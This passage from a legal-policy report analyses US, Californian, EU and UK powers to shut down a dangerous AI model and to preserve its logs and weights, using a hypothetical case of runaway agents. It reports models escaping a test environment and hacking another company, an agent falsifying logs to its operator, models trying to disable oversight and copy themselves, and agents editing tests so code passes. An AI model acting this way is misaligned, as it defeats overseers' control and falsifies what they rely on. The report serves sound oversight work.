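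Section 202(c) would not apply either, because nothing is wrong with the electricity supply. Section 215A could become available during the evening if investigators found that the agents had reached a power company's control systems. The president and the Energy Secretary could then order the building's owner to turn off the developer's servers. The owner is willing to obey a valid order, so the servers might be off before midnight. Cutting the building's power would probably not stop them, because its generators would start.

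Otherwise, officials would do best to go to court. The Justice Department or one of the hacked companies could ask for a restraining order against the developer, the compute operator and the building's owner. One order could stop the model on the rented servers, forbid the developer to run its stored copy elsewhere, and require everyone to preserve the logs and weights. Making the developer hand over the logs and weights would take further legal steps. The compute operator could show its customer the order, and the developer would risk punishment for contempt if it restarted the model.

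The developer's objection that the evidence is weak would matter more in court than under any of the emergency statutes, because a judge would have to assess the evidence before anything was switched off. Lawyers would have six hours to choose a claim, collect sworn statements from investigators and reach a judge. If the judge then wanted to hear from the developer's engineers, who say they are already fixing the fault, the model could still be running on Saturday morning.

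## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposed shutdown power

Congress wrote every power described so far for some other purpose. Two proposals, neither of which is law, would create powers specifically for dangerous AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a model after certain kinds of incident. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants the state to have a similar power.

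In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human directing them to. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", as quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23. That was days after the disclosure, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

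### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

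The largest developers would qualify easily, but a new company would not qualify until the year after its revenue passed the threshold, however dangerous its first model. The wording is also ambiguous about new models from established companies. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not cover a model released this year, because that model earned nothing last year. A court would more likely read the phrase as covering all of a company's large models, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt.

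The computing threshold is set in dollars, so as cloud computing gets cheaper, a developer can use more of it before reaching $100 million. The bill partly deals with this by requiring Homeland Security to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Officials would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do, and how companies make the weights available.

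A company that only owns a data center probably falls outside the bill, because it supplies a building and electricity but does not operate an AI system or offer one to anyone. A cloud provider that only rents servers to a developer is probably outside it too. A provider that sells access to the developer's model through its own service, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have done with Anthropic's models, may be covered.

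The revenue threshold creates another gap. In the Brown University study's example, the medium-sized firm would fall below the threshold, so the bill would not cover it. The developer would meet the threshold but could not stop the firm's agent.

### Four kinds of incident

Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
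- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is by far the broadest. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but the definition also covers other behavior and does not require harm. A coding agent that edits a test so that its faulty program will pass is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and if that counts, the Secretary could find a covered incident almost any week.

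The drafters had no accepted threshold to copy. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate a problem, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The trigger is too narrow in another way, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill tells Homeland Security to consider making companies prepare for a "credible risk" of an incident, but a risk alone would not support an emergency order.

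The bill does less than its sponsors promise. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. But the bill would not have applied in June, because officials cited only a risk of misuse, which is not a covered incident. The Commerce Department would still have needed its export-control letter.

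The Hugging Face break-in is a closer fit, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. The government could reasonably reply that the environment stopped being controlled when the models got out of it. OpenAI could answer that the bill does not define "other structured testing". A developer might also argue that the bill does not cover a model not yet offered to anyone outside the company.

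The text is dated July 13, so the drafters had probably written the exclusion before they knew about the break-in. Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and the exclusion sensibly protects them from a shutdown order for finding it. It would protect them just as well if it covered only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

### The order, its deadlines and its penalties

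Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would act through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The Secretary, again acting through CISA's director, alone decides whether to issue the order, but must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Nobody has to declare a national emergency or find a foreign threat. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and can require any of the four actions. The company must then tell users how the order affects them, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), and confirm that it has complied. CISA would verify compliance,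 inspecting the site if necessary.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company carries out an order's follow-up duties | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | 60 days after the order |

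The bill does not require a company to ask for reconsideration before going to court. A court of appeals can normally suspend an agency's order while reviewing it, so a developer with a strong case might get relief within days. Without a suspension, an order could last indefinitely, because the bill sets no expiry date and does not require the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed. A grid security order under the Federal Power Act ends after 15 days unless the president acts again.

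A company that disobeys an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. Officials can impose these penalties only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, so a developer that refused an order would not have to pay immediately. To get faster results, Homeland Security could ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an injunction.

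A violation that results from a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Congress presumably does not want to fine companies for small faults in their paperwork or software. Read literally, though, the clause could undermine the whole scheme by excusing a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the developer repaired it within a month.

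### The bill in the test case

If the developer in the test case is large enough, the bill's trigger fits the case better than any existing law's does. Agents that the developer can no longer constrain meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Officials would not need to show a foreign interest, a shortage of computing power or an attack on the electricity grid, and the Secretary could sign an order by six o'clock.

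The developer refuses, however, and the bill gives officials no way to bypass it. The Secretary could not issue an order to the compute operator or the building's owner. If the operator stopped the servers anyway, it would lack the liability protection that IEEPA and the Defense Production Act give companies that comply with orders issued under them.

The Justice Department would therefore still spend Friday evening looking for a judge, but it would have a better claim to bring. Instead of arguing that the developer had broken a hacking law, its lawyers could show the judge a statutory order that the developer had disobeyed. They could also ask the judge to bind the compute operator.

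### California's proposal

Newsom has changed his mind, at least about the need for shutdown switches. In 2024 he vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 order to state agencies. He also asked a group of experts how companies and the state could make sure someone can stop a dangerous model.

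Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Because such an order would take effect immediately, any court review would come afterwards. The announcement justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

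California's plan is broader than the House bill. Besides creating the shutdown power, it would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsweek reports that companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days under current state law, and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. These shorter deadlines may matter as much as the shutdown power, because officials cannot order a company to stop something they don't know about. The House bill keeps the 15-day limit.

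A California shutdown order could have effects far outside the state because several leading developers have their headquarters there. If the state could order executives in San Francisco to withdraw a model, it would not need to find the servers running it in Texas or Ohio. But the order would also cut off customers in the other 49 states, and a developer would surely argue that one state cannot make that decision for the rest. The legislature would have to decide who signs an order, what counts as an emergency and how a company can appeal.

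California is also using the courts, which are slower. The week of Newsom's announcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place.

### The debate over kill switches

The sponsors' best argument is that officials who lack a suitable statute will improvise. Lieu wrote that the federal response in June relied on "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Just Security also took the June order as evidence that companies and officials need more stable regulation. They are right about the procedure, since the bill gives a company the routes of appeal that the export-control letter lacked. But the bill would leave the export power in place, and a future Commerce Secretary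 might still prefer that power because it can be used without an incident.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who and what, since it names the official and lists the actions. The objection is stronger on when an order would be justified, because the bill's definition of loss of control covers so much ordinary misbehavior.

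A vague trigger also makes the power easier to abuse. A president who disliked a developer could probably find an unintended goal somewhere in its models' behavior. The ruling that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. The Secretary must keep the order proportionate and report it to Congress, and a court can review it. But most of these checks would operate only after the model was offline, and the report to Congress has no deadline. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard, because officials would have to justify the order again to keep it in force.

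Another worry is that a mandatory switch would give attackers a new target. A hostile government that hacked the switch could shut down a service that thousands of businesses use, and it might be able to do the same with a forged order. But Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, when no law required a switch, so large developers evidently have a similar capability already. The bill would also leave the controls with the company rather than the government. The added risk therefore seems modest, provided that CISA does not make every company build an identical mechanism. The bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, but CISA could write one into its rules.

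A more serious problem is the possible harm to hospitals and utilities, some of which may come to depend on the model that officials want to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents require different measures. Blocking an account might stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know which measure would stop the incident with the least disruption.

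When CISA writes rules in advance of an emergency, the bill would require it to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. An emergency order, however, would have to be proportionate only to the incident. The bill does not tell the Secretary to weigh the harm that losing the model would cause, for example to a hospital that relies on it.

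Some critics think lawmakers are working on the wrong problem. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He prefers mandatory monitoring. The July break-in only partly weakens his argument, because breaking into another company's computers is different from resisting a shutdown. Supporters of the bill reply that Congress should create the power before it is needed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, notes that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

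Gates's preference for monitoring does not really count against a shutdown power, because monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on what it finds, and officials need it to know when to order a shutdown. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would address monitoring by directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking agents, identifying who built them and revoking their access.

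Fear of slowing innovation has had the most effect in Congress so far. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. In September he asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

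Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the House bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He thinks customers will trust developers who can stop their own agents. A shutdown mechanism does look technically easy to build for a model that runs only on servers the developer controls. Uncertainty may be the bigger burden, because a business that builds its product on one model has to plan for the day the government switches that model off, as Legion LegalTech discovered in June. A statute with a clear trigger would reduce that uncertainty, but the House bill's trigger is not yet clear enough.

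### After the November elections

In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That now looks unlikely, since Giella found little movement toward federal AI standards by mid-November. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce it.

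They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, describes plans for bills on independent testing, companies' liability and the electricity costs of data centers. The plans it lists do not include a shutdown power. Any such law is unlikely to be enacted while Donald Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Before the elections, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Congress could override a veto, or attach the provision to a spending or defense bill that has to pass.

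Trump might accept a kill switch more easily than mandatory testing because it would give new authority to his own cabinet. Some Democrats may hesitate for the same reason. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including a majority of Republicans, supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the result covers companies' ability to stop a model, not whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should decide when to use it.

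A California law would not need the president's signature, but Newsom's recommendations are not binding, and the state legislature would have to turn them into a bill. Newsom is in the final months of his governorship, as Reed Smith's *What’s new in California’s response to AI workforce disruption* notes, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

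## Compelled preservation and handover of logs and model weights

Even a statute written for dangerous AI systems might let officials stop a model without helping anyone find out why it went wrong. Investigators would need the logs for that, and perhaps the weights. Officials could order whoever holds them to preserve them, allow an inspection, or hand over a copy. In the United States, an investigator can forbid deletion with a letter, but usually needs a judge's approval to get a copy of users' conversations. Congress has not created a procedure for model weights, and an ordinary search warrant is probably the best way to get them.

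### Why investigators want logs and weights

Investigators can use logs to learn which account gave the agents their instructions, which computers the agents entered, and whether they created passwords that would let them back in. Investigators need this information quickly, because victims cannot lock out an intruder they don't know about. But the developer's logs may be wrong. In the Brown University example, the agent gave false logs to the firm running it. So investigators would also want records from the compute operator and the network carriers, which an agent is less likely to have altered.

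With the weights, investigators can rerun the same version of the model, see whether it repeats the behavior, and test whether the developer's repair works. Developers replace their models often, so that version may be gone within weeks unless someone keeps it. To do this, investigators would also need the agents' instructions, the software that connected the agents to other computers, and servers powerful enough to run the model.

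Some evidence disappears when a server loses power. Its working memory may hold details of the task an agent was carrying out, so technicians should copy that memory before turning the machine off, if the delay is safe.

Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Safeguards such as classifiers often run as separate programs, so someone who stole only the weights would have the model without those safeguards. Nobody could recall the stolen copy. The US government has lost dangerous software before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers had used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals.

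Inspection avoids most of this risk. Investigators could test the model on the developer's servers, or on the compute operator's if they did not trust the developer. They could also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check that the developer had not substituted another version.

### American powers, from hours to months

| Tool | Who approves it | Likely speed | Logs | Weights |
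|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter | An investigator | Hours | Preserve only | Arguably, preserve only |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider, voluntarily | Hours | Yes, if someone may die or be seriously hurt | Unclear |
| Search warrant | A judge | Hours to days | Yes | Yes, with a link to a crime |
| Agency subpoena | The agency, then a judge if the company refuses | Weeks or months | Company records; limited access to conversations | Arguably |
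| DPA section 705 | The president or a department, then a judge if the company refuses | Days to months | Yes, for the Act's purposes | Inspection, arguably |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when communications and cloud companies must give customers' data to the government. Under section 2703(f) (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*), a provider must preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" at the government's request while officials seek a court order. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. *Preservation Requests and the Fourth Amendment* (Tadayon) describes companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon copying users' account information every day in response to these requests.

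The USENIX slide *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* explains that a preservation letter covers only records that already exist. If an attack happened at nine, investigators who had sent a letter at six would have to send another to preserve the attack's logs. Section 2703(f) sets no penalty for ignoring a letter, although destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime.

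The phrase "other evidence" seems broad enough to include weights, but the Act applies only to certain businesses. These include "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. A cloud provider qualifies, and a chatbot developer probably does for its users' conversations, but a landlord that supplies only a building and electricity does not. If a developer keeps its weights on rented servers, the weights are among the cloud provider's customer files, so a letter to the provider would cover them fairly naturally. A developer that stored its own weights could argue that the Act did not apply because it held them as their owner.

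The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects that the government can have data copied this way without probable cause or any factual basis. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, allows officials to seize evidence without a warrant if someone may destroy it before they can get one, but they still need probable cause. The objection is strongest when a letter covers millions of ordinary users, and much weaker for the logs of agents that officials have already traced to a break-in.

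A provider may also choose to hand over communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. That might cover an attack on a hospital, but not the theft of a software company's files. Because disclosure is voluntary, the government could not use this exception to compel a developer that refused to cooperate.

### Search warrants

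Investigators generally need a warrant to read users' conversations. The Stored Communications Act requires one for messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages and some cloud data, the Act also allows a subpoena or a court order, with notice to the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email of any age, and prosecutors now normally get one.

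The warrant process can be quick, since federal judges can issue warrants by telephone and no officer has to be present while a provider collects the data. Officers must carry out an ordinary search between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge finds good cause to allow another time.

Ordinary federal search warrants cover evidence of a crime and property used to commit one, not just communications, and they allow officers to copy electronic files. A judge could therefore authorize officers to copy model weights, or to seal a copy at the data center until the court decided who could examine it.

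Investigators may struggle to show that there was a crime, since federal hacking law generally requires knowledge or intent. They could still get a warrant if they had good reason to suspect that a customer had directed the attack, or that the developer had knowingly let it continue. If the evidence pointed only to a malfunction, they might be unable to get a warrant, the best legal route to the weights, in the kind of emergency that worried officials most.

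### Agency subpoenas and the FTC

A federal agency can demand documents without showing a judge that a crime has probably occurred. For example, the Stored Communications Act lets an agency with subpoena power require a provider to identify a customer and disclose their payment details, connection times and network addresses. Those records could be enough to find out who was running an AI agent.

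The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is already using its subpoena power against frontier developers. On October 14, 2026, it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI organizations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer.

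These demands suit an investigation into whether companies misled customers about safety. They would be too slow during an attack, because a company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, and the FTC has to go to court if the company still refuses. The agency's definition of documents includes logs and electronic files, so it could try to demand weights. Curi's account of the October demands does not mention weights.

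### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president obtain information, require reports, make a company keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "premises or property". Officials could use the record-keeping power to make a developer start logging activity it does not normally record, which a preservation letter cannot do.

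A demand under the Defense Production Act (DPA) must serve the Act's enforcement or administration, which includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. An official must first define the demand's scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no agency already has adequate data. An investigation of one AI incident does not clearly fit these purposes. Officials would have a stronger case if they had already ordered a compute operator to reserve servers under Title I, because they could inspect the servers to check compliance.

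"Property" arguably includes a file of model weights, but a power to inspect property does not clearly include a power to take a copy. For documents, a company can avoid sending its originals by giving the government a sworn copy or by agreeing with it on what they contain. Sending a copy of a paper ledger is less of a burden than sending the original, but a copy of model weights gives the government the whole asset, so a developer would much prefer to agree on the facts.

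A company that refuses a subpoena can face a court order and then punishment for contempt. Willful violations of the section carry a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The section's text extends the power for two years after the DPA ends, so the power might continue past the December 11 deadline. But the Code includes a note that the section itself terminates, which a company could cite to dispute the extra two years.

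President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on this power to make AI companies report on their most capable models. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. The proposal, published on govinfo, would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run using more than 10²⁶ calculations and on very large computing clusters. Companies would also have had 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions, including who owned and held the model weights and how the company protected them. The department did not propose collecting the weights. It expected the rules to cover no more than 15 companies at first.

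The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the order "stretches the statute beyond its textual and historical purposes". Commerce answered that military suppliers would soon depend on these models, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. That is a reasonable basis for an industry survey, which the statute expressly allows, but a weaker one for demanding one company's logs after an accident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* nevertheless includes the DPA among the laws that a government could use to regulate AI.

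President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), and Commerce never finalized the proposed rules. The statute did not change, so a president could issue a similar order again. Rozenshtein points out that even this modest use of the DPA drew sharp criticism from Republicans.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The largest known preservation order against an AI developer came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

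In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for the deletions and that many privacy laws provided for them. By May it still had not told her whether it would save the data without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

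According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team services and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored. Such agreements could leave a serious gap after an AI incident, because the developer might have no record of a dangerous agent's conversations to preserve.

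OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by proposing an "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

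The privacy objection was serious, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. But the order did not give the newspapers those conversations, which OpenAI kept in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The order was broad partly because OpenAI had not offered a narrower way to save the evidence.

The parties eventually settled the dispute themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new logs as of September 26, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to almost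 90 websites the newspapers named.

In a separate dispute over handing over logs, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. In March, Wang told the company to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

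OpenAI continued to delete conversations for the almost four months between the January hearing and the preservation order. In an emergency, officials would do better to ask immediately for a narrow set of logs, such as the suspected accounts' logs from the previous month, and argue about the rest later.

### The House bill and the EU's AI Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is unusual because its preservation clause explicitly covers model weights as well as telemetry. The U.S. House text does not define telemetry, so a developer could argue that it means technical measurements and not users' conversations. The text also does not set a date when the developer can delete the material.

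The duty to preserve would begin only after the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order, so a company could lose important evidence during the 15 days it has to report an incident. The drafters could fix this by starting the duty when the company discovers the incident.

The clause does not require a company to hand over its weights. The Secretary could subpoena documents and inspect the site to verify compliance. These powers would probably let the Secretary get logs and examine a model, but a developer would dispute whether its weights were a "document".

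In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission specific powers to inspect general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documents that developers must keep, along with other information it needs to check whether they are following the law. If that is not enough, or if a model may pose risks across the Union, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

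Article 92 does not mention weights. "Other technical means" could include tests run directly on the weights at the developer's facilities, which would give inspectors most of what they need without creating another copy. Access probably does not include permission to take the weights away.

Unlike American officials seeking a warrant, the Commission does not have to suspect a crime. But its process is slow because it must state its reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article lets officials seize the model or imposes an emergency duty to preserve logs. The power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market comes from Article 93.

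### Trade secrets and data stored abroad

A company generally cannot refuse a warrant or subpoena just because the material is a trade secret. The law mostly restricts what officials do with the material afterwards. Section 705 of the DPA makes it a crime to publish confidential information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The House bill would exempt companies' submissions from public-records laws. These rules may deter a careless official, but they would not stop a foreign spy. A judge who allows officials to obtain a copy of the weights should therefore also decide where it is kept and who can use it.

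American law can reach data stored abroad. In 2013, Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the issue in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to preserve and disclose data it controls, wherever the servers are. If an American cloud provider held a developer's weights in Dublin, officials could get them with a warrant served in the United States.

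Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can challenge a demand for the contents of a customer's communications only if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither an American nor living in the United States. It must also reasonably believe that disclosure could break the law of a country that has a suitable data-sharing agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. The provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change the demand. While the judge decides, it must preserve the data but does not have to hand it over, unless the court finds an urgent need such as a danger to someone's life.

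An American developer could not use this procedure to protect its own weights, because the customer must be foreign. The procedure also would not help users in countries without an agreement, though a provider can still ask a court to consider the conflict with foreign law under older legal principles. This matters in the European Union, where privacy law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign court orders.

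### Preserving and collecting the evidence in the test case

At six o'clock, officials should send preservation letters to both the developer and the compute operator. The operator will not act on a phone call, but the Stored Communications Act requires it to comply with a written request. The operator could copy the rented servers, including their working memory, before anyone turned them off. That would save the working copy of the weights and any logs stored there, although some of the data might be encrypted.

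The developer might ignore its letter and delete the logs in its own storage. The restraining order that officials were already seeking could forbid that. A judge would probably find it easier to order the developer to keep its files than to shut down a product that millions of people used.

To get the evidence that night, prosecutors would need a search warrant, which they could request from a judge by telephone. It would let them collect the logs and the working copy of the weights from the operator, without the developer's help. The weakest part of their application would be the evidence of a crime, because they know about the break-ins but not whether any person intended them. They would have to persuade the judge that a customer was probably directing the agents or that the developer was knowingly letting them continue. If they were still preparing the application after ten o'clock,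 they would also need permission for a nighttime search.

The judge might reasonably treat the logs and the weights differently. Investigators need the logs immediately to warn victims, but they could leave the weights sealed at the data center over the weekend. The developer could then ask for supervised tests on Monday, before any government office had a copy to protect.

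## United Kingdom: emergency regulations, national-security directions and the rejected shutdown power

American officials in the test case would need one legal power to stop the model and others to preserve its logs and obtain its weights. A British minister could do all of this with a single set of emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, if the agents threatened serious damage in the United Kingdom. But no government is known to have used Part 2. In September 2026, ministers rejected a power specifically to shut down dangerous AI systems, though a month later they proposed new powers to investigate AI companies.

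### What counts as an emergency

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also counts. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves or may cause one of a fixed list of harms, including death, illness, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

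AI agents that disabled a hospital's computers or a bank's payment system could easily meet this definition. Agents that copied files from a few software companies probably would not, because the list does not mention stolen data and the damage has to be serious. It doesn't matter who caused the event or whether it happened abroad. Unlike a US president acting under IEEPA, a British minister would therefore not need a foreign attacker.

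Before making regulations, the minister must be satisfied that the emergency is happening or about to happen, that new rules are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. The UK government's review of the Act (2022) described Part 2 as available "in the event that existing powers are insufficient". The Act's test of necessity is fairly broad. Even if another law might already cover the problem, new rules can be necessary if relying on that law would risk serious delay, if it "might be insufficiently effective", or if officials would take too long to find out whether it applies.

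The last of these conditions is particularly useful in an AI emergency, because few people could say with confidence whether Britain's older statutes cover an AI developer. A minister who had to act quickly could treat that uncertainty as a reason to make new regulations.

### What emergency regulations can order

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any Secretary of State (a senior cabinet minister) can make them alone. The regulations must begin with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the measures are proportionate and compatible with human rights. The minister must consult the governments of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland if the regulations affect them, but can skip this if time is short.

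Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can prohibit specified activities, override other legislation, let officials give orders "whether written or oral", and provide for the confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation". The Act lists purposes for which ministers may make regulations, including protecting communications and health services, but the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* describe that list as "not exhaustive".

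Part 2 does not mention computers or AI, but these words are broad enough to cover every kind of shutdown order. One document could require a cloud provider to stop a customer's model, a carrier to disconnect the building, and whoever held the logs and weights to hand over copies. No American statute described so far combines these powers.

The penalties for disobeying emergency regulations are weaker, with a maximum of three months in prison and a "level 5" fine. That fine is £5,000 in Scotland but has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015. The regulations also cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or change criminal procedure.

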